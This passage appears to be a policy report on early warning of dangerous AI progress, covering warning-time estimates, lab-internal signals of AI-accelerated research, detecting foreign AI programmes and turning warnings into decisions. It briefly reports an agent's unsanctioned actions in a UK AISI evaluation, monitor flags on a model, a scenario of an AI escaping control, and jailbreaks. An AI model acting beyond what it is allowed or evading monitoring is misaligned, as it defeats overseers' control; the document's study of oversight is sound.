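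The difference between a one-off step and a faster trend matters to anyone planning ahead. After a step, models improve at the old rate from a higher level, so the gap above the old trend stays the same. If the pace itself has increased, the gap keeps growing. Suppose the best models normally gain 14 index points a year. A step of five points leaves them five points above the old trend from then on, while a doubled pace leaves them 4.7 points above it after four months and 14 points above it after a year. Officials would want to know which had happened by the four-month mark, when nobody could yet tell the two apart.

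Anthropic's staff could have distinguished a one-time jump in capability from an acceleration sooner than outsiders could, because the evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders learned about them on 5 November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that someone who looks only at public models can still defend the idea of a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.)

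The jump also looked more sudden to outsiders because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. The model was most plausibly a real jump in cyber ability and, for Anthropic's models in general, an early point on a faster trend. The claim about a faster trend relies on scores that Anthropic calculated and few outsiders have checked.

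### How much warning a trend gives

If a time horizon H doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to H*, the horizon that officials consider dangerous, and solving for t gives the time until the trend gets there. Officials can use only what remains after the delays:

warning time = d × log₂(H*/H) − (delays in testing, reporting and deciding)

If the time horizon is now 16 hours and the danger threshold is 160 hours, or four working weeks, the horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.32 doublings. That is 13.3 months at a doubling time of four months, and 9.7 months at METR's 89 days. If a developer uses each new model internally for six months before the government hears of it, and officials then need one month to test it and two to decide, the delays add up to nine months. That leaves 4.3 months of warning at the slower pace and 0.7 at the faster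 one. The threshold and the delays are illustrative, and nobody has shown that danger begins at 160 hours.

The formula is most useful for showing which errors matter. With METR's older estimate of a 109-day doubling time, the trend would take 11.9 months to go from 16 to 160 hours, so the January change of tasks alone cut the calculated warning time by more than two months. The starting point is even less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, more than the rise from 16 to 160 hours.

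Using horizons from real work would instead lengthen the estimate. OpenAI's October figures suggest a starting point of two and a half hours, which has to double six times to reach 160 hours. That takes 24 months at the four-month pace and leaves 15 months after the delays. A minister who hears only one of these figures will be either too relaxed or too alarmed, so a briefing should give the range and explain which kind of task each figure describes.

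A one-off jump that doubles the horizon would use up one doubling time, or four months, and cut the warning from 4.3 months to 0.3. If the horizon instead starts doubling every two months, the trend would reach 160 hours in 6.6 months and the decision would come more than two months too late. Governments have little control over the pace, but they can shorten the delays. Learning about models when internal use begins would add six months of warning in each case.

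### Signs inside the laboratories

All the public measures describe models that someone outside the company has already tested. Companies have four kinds of information that could give earlier warning: results from intermediate versions of a model, the share of research that AI does, the allocation of computing power, and the gap between internal and released models.

Developers save and test intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. One general measure is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over time and has proposed using it to monitor the pace of development. Unlike METR's tasks, perplexity has no ceiling at which it stops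 working, and a company knows it before training ends. But it doesn't show which dangerous skills a model is acquiring, and it leaves out much of what later training and better tools add. Companies' figures would also be comparable only if they were measured on the same text.

The share of research done by AI relates more closely to governments' fear that models speed up the creation of stronger models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A month earlier, it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

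The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% of the time and go 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work for this effect alone to double the pace. However, AI can also help with work that people still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this help. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI had automated all of it. The automation index is therefore a poor measure of how fast research is going now, although it is a good sign of where research is heading.

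Staff surveys are a worse way to recognise a jump in capability. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

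How companies allocate computing power is harder to misjudge, because they have to pay for it. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before, so an official who watched only for larger training runs would have missed the acceleration. The amount of computing used by agents that do research is a more useful sign. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. Among the heaviest users it was worth $23,000 or more. Rising use shows that staff find the agents valuable, although they may also be spending more on work of little importance.

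The gap between internal and released models is probably the most useful of the four. Measuring it takes only dates and scores, and officials can understand the result without judging how research works. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR got 1.9 when it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. But only the developer can supply the data, and the state laws on internal models don't require such scores unless they are relevant to a catastrophic risk.

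Anthropic's case shows that a developer can publicly report being below a warning threshold when its own estimate is close to it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company set its threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic placed itself below the threshold. It was less certain in the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, its central estimate was that AI sped up progress by a factor of just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

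Anthropic publicly reported that it had not crossed its early warning threshold, but the evidence was barely enough to tell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Reporting the estimate with its range would have been more useful to officials than reporting whether it was above or below the threshold.

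METR could make these judgements because its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal scores and about 15 interviews. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access and tested the model on five tasks. The longer stay produced much better information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

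That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a government that can protect it. Officials with the unredacted report could examine METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and its tentative finding that shortages of computing power, data or ideas are unlikely to stop further progress over the next year. If both are right, the doubling time in the warning formula will get shorter, and any estimate that treats it as constant will be too optimistic.

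## Detecting advanced AI programmes abroad

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't be certain whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. American or British officials assessing a Chinese programme have to do so from outside, while its owners may be trying to mislead them. They need to know whether a programme exists, how capable its models are, and what it is for. Evidence that helps with one of these questions may be useless for the others. A satellite picture of a huge new data centre shows that its owners will soon have a lot of computing power, but it reveals little about how good their models are and doesn't show whether they plan to sell chatbots or attack power grids.

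The difficulty of detection also depends on who runs the programme. A state project leaves the most traces because it needs its own staff, buildings and chips. A company with state support usually sells or publishes its models, so outsiders know the programme exists and can test what it produces. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the same model can have both commercial and military uses.

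A secret programme inside a known AI company is the hardest to find, because the company already has an innocent reason to own everything the programme needs. A developer with 50,000 chips could assign 5,000 of them and 40 engineers to a military model without building or ordering anything new. A foreign agency would probably need an informant or intercepted messages to find out.

### Indicators and their innocent explanations

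An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a given development is under way than if it is not. Every common indicator of a secret AI programme also has an ordinary explanation:

| Indicator | What it may help to show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large or smuggled chip purchases | Existence; the scale of training | Commercial demand; companies avoiding export controls |
| New data centre | Existence; scale | Cloud services, online shopping, video |
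| Unusual power use and cooling | Whether a known building holds computers | Other industry; an ordinary data centre |
| Recruitment of leading researchers | Existence; ambition | Competition between companies |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Existence; perhaps purpose | Trade secrets; a new job |
| Strict security | How much the owner values the work | Fear of thieves and competitors |
| Copying another model's outputs on a large scale | Capability, and what the copier lacks | A cheap way to improve a commercial product |

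In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb, and he was right. Their silence was strong evidence because academic physicists normally published their results. AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a lack of publications is much weaker evidence today. Stronger evidence would be a group of specialists who all stopped attending conferences in the same month while their colleagues kept going.

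Recruitment may be a more useful sign of an advanced programme. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble hiring the best of them without anyone noticing. But this applies mainly to a new state project, since a company can reassign people it already employs. Security measures are even more ambiguous. The US government encourages American developers to protect their model weights, and a foreign company that does the same may just be careful.

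Distillation, the copying of another model's outputs, is unusual because the developer of the copied model may see it in its own records before any intelligence agency does. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them deny it. Distillation suggests the copier lacks something it would otherwise have to develop itself. It is poor evidence of a secret state programme, which would have good reason to avoid sending millions of questions to American servers.

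### Counting China's chips

Analysts estimate how much computing power Chinese developers have by adding up legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Companies report some of the legal sales, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Barnett notes that investigators who follow payments and supply chains then cannot detect them.

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range runs from too few chips for one very large training run to enough for several at once.

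An estimate based on chip purchases can be too low when Chinese companies rent chips that never enter China. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to them for some time. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers, and the US government is investigating possible smuggling by an executive tied to Megaspeed International.

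The tighter controls may also have produced some evidence about hidden chip reserves. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. If so, the company was probably relying on rented capacity and had no large hidden reserve at home. The delay is only weak evidence, though, because a company with a hidden reserve would also have a reason to complain of shortages.

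### Finding a hidden data centre

The best public work on detection comes from research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a hidden site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It could reach the training threshold in the American state laws in about a month. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site would draw about 140 megawatts.

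Satellites have a good chance of spotting the construction of a large AI data centre. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or that they can always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment may be the best clue. Once a site is running, infrared images might help, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep the building's temperature within a narrow range.

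Agencies looking for advanced AI programmes abroad have many ordinary data centres to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Pilz and Heim's estimate, made with 70% confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim think this is probably too low, partly because their data omit Chinese facilities. The estimate is therefore least reliable for China, the country that American and British agencies most want to understand.

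Analysts can combine pictures with other evidence. Abnormal power use may expose a data centre that looks like a warehouse, but measuring it requires the electricity company's cooperation, and the owner can avoid the grid by generating power on site. Cooling compressors and fans also make noise and vibrations, and computers emit electromagnetic signals. *How to Catch a GPU* treats these as ways to confirm a suspicion about a particular site, including one underground, because they can't be used to search a whole country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds social media posts that mention unexplained building work, and suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

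A determined government could build a data centre under the sea or in a mine. An underwater site would be hard to find once running, but its construction might reveal it, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Large training runs also need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. A mine is much easier to maintain, and its owner can pass off the construction as ordinary mining. The underwater study recommends that intelligence agencies watch for both kinds of site and develop better ways to detect them.

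### What distributed training and better algorithms would hide

All these methods work best on one large site. With distributed training, a developer trains a single model across several sites, so the 140 megawatts could be split among 14 sites of 10 megawatts each. None would stand out in a satellite picture. But the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, so an agency could look for unusual traffic between them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could help, though he warns that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic. A foreign government's providers are also unlikely to cooperate.

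Better algorithms reduce the number of chips and the amount of power a programme needs. At the low end of the range Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a model that once took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000, drawing 16 megawatts. At the high end, it falls sixtyfold in a year, so after one year the same model would take about 1,700 chips drawing 2.3 megawatts, which could fit in an unremarkable building.

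More efficient algorithms help a country that wants to reach today's level in secret more than one that wants to lead. The leading developers can use the same algorithms on their much larger clusters, so a secret programme trying to overtake them would still need a lot of hardware or a method that nobody else has found. An agency that focuses only on the biggest sites might therefore notice a rival trying to take the lead but miss a less advanced programme whose model could still be used to attack hospitals.

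### Combining weak evidence

Analysts often have several weak indicators and need to know how much they prove together. Bayes' rule gives the answer, provided that the analysts can estimate how often each indicator would appear with and without a programme:

P(programme | indicator) = P(indicator | programme) × P(programme) / P(indicator)

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a secret frontier project. It then learns that several leading researchers have stopped publishing. It would expect to see this in 60% of cases where such a project existed and in 10% of cases where it didn't. The probability rises to

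(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

The indicator is six times as likely with a project as without one, yet there is probably still no project, because secret projects were rare to begin with. The agency then finds a large unexplained order for cooling equipment, which it would expect in 50% of real cases and 10% of others. If the two indicators are independent, the new probability is

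(0.50 × 0.24) / (0.50 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.76) = 0.12 / 0.196 = 61%

A project is now more likely than not, but the agency would still be wrong about four times in ten if it concluded that one existed, and a minister would have to weigh the consequences of acting on a false alarm. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same two indicators, an agency that began at 1% would end at 23%, and one that began at 20% would end at 88%. Two analysts with different starting estimates could therefore read the same file in good faith and give opposite advice.

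The weakest assumption is that the two indicators are independent. The researchers may have left to join a commercial start-up, which then ordered the cooling equipment. If this happens often, an agency that has already seen researchers go quiet might expect such an order in 40% of innocent cases instead of 10%. The second indicator would then raise the probability of a programme from 24% to only 28%. If both reports came from the same informant, the second might add nothing.

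Deception can make the indicators less informative, whether a government is hiding a project or faking one. A government that tells its researchers to keep publishing harmless papers might cut the share of real projects that show the first indicator from 60% to 20%. Seeing that indicator would then raise the probability of a project from 5% to only 9.5%. An agency that looked for silent researchers and found none could lower its estimate only to 4.5%, compared with 2.3% without the deception. A government that wants to look stronger than it is could stage indicators. If they appeared in half of all cases without a project, seeing the first one would raise the estimate only to 5.9%.

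There are too few confirmed cases of secret AI programmes to measure these percentages. The calculation is still useful because analysts have to estimate how often they would see the same thing if nothing were wrong. If 10% of ordinary data centres show some suspicious feature, a search of the sites that Pilz and Heim counted would produce about 34 to 133 false leads.

### What tests of released Chinese models reveal

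Governments have much better evidence on foreign capability when a developer publishes its model. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek had reported results about level with those of American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

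P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these values using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then looked up when the best American model had reached the same θ. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek before seeing the results and included private ones. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, which makes it less likely that a faulty set-up explains the gap.

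The public questions may have entered DeepSeek's training data, or DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it. Officials who relied on the developer's figures would have underestimated the American lead by six months. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so confirmation from another government is useful. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

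| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's own benchmarks | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 |

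The overall and cyber figures for GLM-5.2 are based on release dates. CAISI (2026) matched the model, released in June, to GPT-5.2 (December) on overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on cyber capability. The US and UK results agree closely on short cyber tasks. UK AISI considers its result on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

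AISI also warned that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Test results for Kimi K3, released in July, suggested that they hadn't yet. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on a benchmark of exploiting browser flaws, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

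Later estimates disagree even on whether China is catching up. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind on benchmark scores, a record low, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware, writing after the November chip rule, says the gap may have grown to as many as nine months, from between three and six. Bloomberg's figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, and models with such close scores can still differ widely on harder work, as the DeepSeek results showed. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the difference in capability depends on how fast American models improve. If they gain 14 points a year on a capability index, a lag of eight months equals about 9 points, but if their pace doubles, the same lag equals about 19.

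All these tests compare models that the public can use. The gap that matters most to a government is between the best models in each country, including secret ones:

true gap = gap between released models + American developers' internal lead − Chinese developers' internal lead

Suppose the best released Chinese model is eight months behind the best released American one. If American companies keep their best models internal for two months and Chinese companies for six, the true gap is four months. If American companies wait six months and Chinese companies wait one, the gap is 13 months. Tests of released models therefore show only the minimum that Chinese developers can do. A state project that never published anything could be ahead of every model tested without affecting the scores. Benchmarks also cannot show what the project's owners intend to do with it.

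### Two Soviet surprises

Western agencies faced similar problems with Soviet weapons. In the late 1940s American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but not how far the work had got. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In a memorandum dated 20 September, the CIA still put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953.

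Analysts estimated Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb partly from how much uranium ore they thought the country could get, and they underestimated the supply. Soviet spies had also stolen American design information, and counting mines or factories would not have revealed the time this saved. Estimating a country's AI progress from its chips carries fairly similar risks. An analyst can be wrong about the number of chips, and can also miss a stolen model or a better algorithm. If several estimates depend on the same wrong assumption about supply, they will all be wrong.

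But the atomic test itself was easy to detect. On 3 September an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the discovery 20 days later. A developer can train an AI model without producing anything like that dust. If a rival government never uses the model where outsiders can see it, an agency may not learn of its mistake for years.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat's laboratories and fermenters had plausible civilian uses, so satellite pictures couldn't show whether they were meant for weapons.

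In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that investigated in the city, and in 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from people inside it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

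Like a secret effort inside a known AI company, Biopreparat had a legitimate business that explained its staff and equipment. The case suggests that agencies should spend less on counting such a company's buildings and more on finding people who know what happens in them. It also shows that an accident can reveal a hidden programme, although its owners may persuade reasonable people for more than a decade that nothing unusual happened.

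### Can rivals see each other's projects?

In their influential *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying, but it works only if rivals can detect a project abroad and recognise in time that it has become dangerous.

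Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that satellites could easily observe a state's AI project. That is plausible for the kind of project they have in mind, a single enormous site. Their critics focus on what else a rival would need to know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than they acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. West Point's Modern War Institute lists the problem among the first limits of the nuclear analogy, because people often assume that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

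The critics have the better argument on capability, because a foreign agency would have much less evidence than METR had inside Anthropic, and even METR was unsure. Purpose is even harder to judge, because a company that trains a model to speed up its own research looks much the same from outside whether it wants customers or military dominance. The Soviet atomic case shows the danger of relying on such estimates, since a government planning sabotage on the CIA's timetable for the Soviet bomb would have acted almost four years too late.

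Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable countries would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the right stabilising measures could help. This is a reasonable prediction of how frightened governments behave, even when they can't observe rival projects accurately. But if they act on what they believe, poor information makes the arrangement more dangerous. A state might attack a harmless project after misreading two correlated indicators, or leave a dangerous one alone because its owners had hidden it well. States that want stable deterrence would therefore have to let rivals see more of their work, which would give those rivals more to copy.

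Barnett observes that states which refuse to let treaty inspectors into military data centres may also refuse to open classified research programmes. A country without a secret programme would then be unable to prove it, and a suspicious rival would have little reason to become less suspicious.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed on a modest way to exchange some of this information. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's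 *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a way for each government to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared methods could make test results easier to compare, but American officials would not learn from them which models Chinese officials had tested or what the results were.

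Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. While the two governments were trying to build trust on AI, the American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day over China's objections, making it harder for China to develop the technology.

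Even a working US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. American developers report control incidents to the federal government voluntarily, so Washington might have nothing to pass on until the damage was visible.

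The channel would be most useful to intelligence agencies for testing innocent explanations. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers shut down an American hospital's network, American officials would have to decide whether it was an attack or an experiment gone wrong. A warning from Beijing within hours, with logs that investigators could check, would be good evidence of an accident. An assurance without supporting evidence would be much weaker, because a government that had ordered the attack could give one too.

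## From a warning to a decision

A signal is a fact that points to a danger, and a warning is a judgement delivered to someone able to act. In UK AISI's incident of July 2026, the signal came on 25 July, when an agent took the first unsanctioned action. The evaluators got their warning on 28 July, when security monitoring flagged the traffic, and they stopped every run in less than an hour. Nearly all the delay came before the warning. In a government, the same sequence is spread across more organisations, because the person who sees the signal may work for a company, the person who interprets it may work for an agency, and the person who can act may work for the president.

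### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of signals lost in noise. In autumn 1941 American codebreakers read a Japanese request for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was asking similar questions about other ports, so the request stood out less then than it does in hindsight. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant material, surrounded by far too much that was irrelevant.

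Warning signals from frontier AI are noisy too. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, a monitor raised 34 serious flags about GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 flags, and somebody would have to pick out the one that mattered. But officials have few developers to watch, and many of the clearest signals never leave the companies, so noise is probably a bigger problem for a developer's security staff than for a government.

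Two other failures from 1941 are better comparisons for governments. Washington showed its decoded messages to a small group that did not include the commanders in Hawaii, much as California's confidential summaries may never reach the NSA. Washington also sent Hawaii a warning of possible hostile action, but a vague warning lets people prepare for the danger they already have in mind. The army commander there expected sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

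Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known cases, he found, the worst mistakes came more often from the leaders who received the intelligence than from the people who collected it. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it according to what they already believe. They could do the same with the findings from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which a minister could cite as a reason either to act or to wait.

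Betts also thought that every remedy creates a new problem. An agency that warns earlier will be wrong more often, and people will stop listening. Israel mobilised at great expense in May 1973 and no war came, which made its leaders more reluctant to mobilise that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse also looks like a false alarm, because little harm followed when the company published it. AI warnings may be harder to learn from than military ones, because if officials restrict a model and nothing happens, they can't easily tell whether the restriction prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

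### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose that acting costs C and fully prevents a loss L. If the danger is real with probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so officials should act when

p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. Officials who wait until the probability of a disaster exceeds 50% would act far too late.

Few measures prevent the whole loss. If a measure prevents only a fraction e of it, the threshold becomes C/(eL). When C is 5% of L, a measure that prevents half the loss is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 10%, and one that prevents less than 5% of the loss is never worth its cost.

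Waiting can be worthwhile if better evidence is coming. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the danger is real, and a conclusive test will take a month. If the danger is real, there is a 20% chance that it causes damage before the result arrives. Officials could also impose a temporary hold, which would prevent any damage during that month but carry a loss of 0.1.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
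| Do nothing | 0.10 × 20 = 2.00 |
| Act now | 1.00 |
| Wait for the test, then act if the danger is real | 0.10 × (0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.48 |
| Impose a hold, then act if the danger is real | 0.10 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20 |

The hold does best in the table because it is reversible and gives time to learn. Waiting for a test result without a hold is still better than acting at once, unless the chance of being too late is above 47%. That chance would be well above 47% if a developer were about to publish a model's weights. Real tests are rarely conclusive, so the table makes both options that rely on a test look better than they are.

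False alarms are a normal result of following the rule. At a probability of 5%, 19 warnings in 20 are false, and officials who act on ten such warnings have a 60% chance of finding no real danger behind any of them. This is tolerable as long as people keep responding. If a fifth of those still responding stop after each false alarm, three false alarms leave the measure only 51% as effective and raise the threshold for acting from 5% to almost 10%.

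Nobody can measure p, C or L precisely for frontier AI. The rule can still help two officials who disagree about a model find out whether they disagree about the chance of harm, the cost of preventing it or its size.

### A scenario and today's institutions

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, divide emergency preparedness into detection, escalation and response. The government detects a threat when it receives information about it. An official then escalates by recognising the threat and passing the information to senior people, whose response has to come in time. The paper tests the American system on three scenarios: an AI that escapes control after speeding up its own development, the theft of a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons.

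In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's previous model made its research two to three times as fast, and the new one may make it ten times as fast, according to preliminary estimates. The safety team asks for a slowdown. The company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees want to alert the government but don't know whom to contact.

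In December 2026, federal officials might well not hear of this. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, the NSA's benchmark covers cyber skills, and a state summary could arrive three months later without mentioning the speed-up. Wasil and colleagues point out that even the federal reporting rules in force in 2024 required a company to report the results of formal safety tests but not a capability that its staff noticed in other ways. They recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. Interviewing ten people at each of five companies every month would mean 600 interviews a year, which a small team could manage.

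If an engineer did call CAISI, the official who answered could tell NIST's director, the White House office to which the centre informally reports, or the NSA. Because the warning could go to any of them, each office may assume that another has taken charge. The warning is also easy to dismiss, since faster research doesn't sound like a weapon. Wasil and colleagues want a hotline with trained staff and an emergency office that can alert the president's security advisers.

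For the first 48 hours, they recommend halting the model's development, securing its weights and convening experts. Officials probably could not order the halt quickly. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives them no such power, and an export control on access by foreigners would leave the company's American staff free to continue.

They probably should not order it on this evidence either. Anthropic's employees guessed that a model had made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The scenario's preliminary figure of ten could be a similar mistake. A better response might be a short hold on the most sensitive research while outside evaluators check the number, though that too would need the company's consent or a legal power that officials could use within days.

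### The June suspension

The government did act against Anthropic in June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to the company that cited national security authorities. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff.

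CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive did not call for a general shutdown. The restriction was narrower, though still very broad, and Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide to be sure of complying.

The warning was a report of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, these were minor and also worked on other companies' models. Transformer reported that the testing centre's own evaluations had little influence on the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell who had judged the jailbreaks dangerous or on what evidence.

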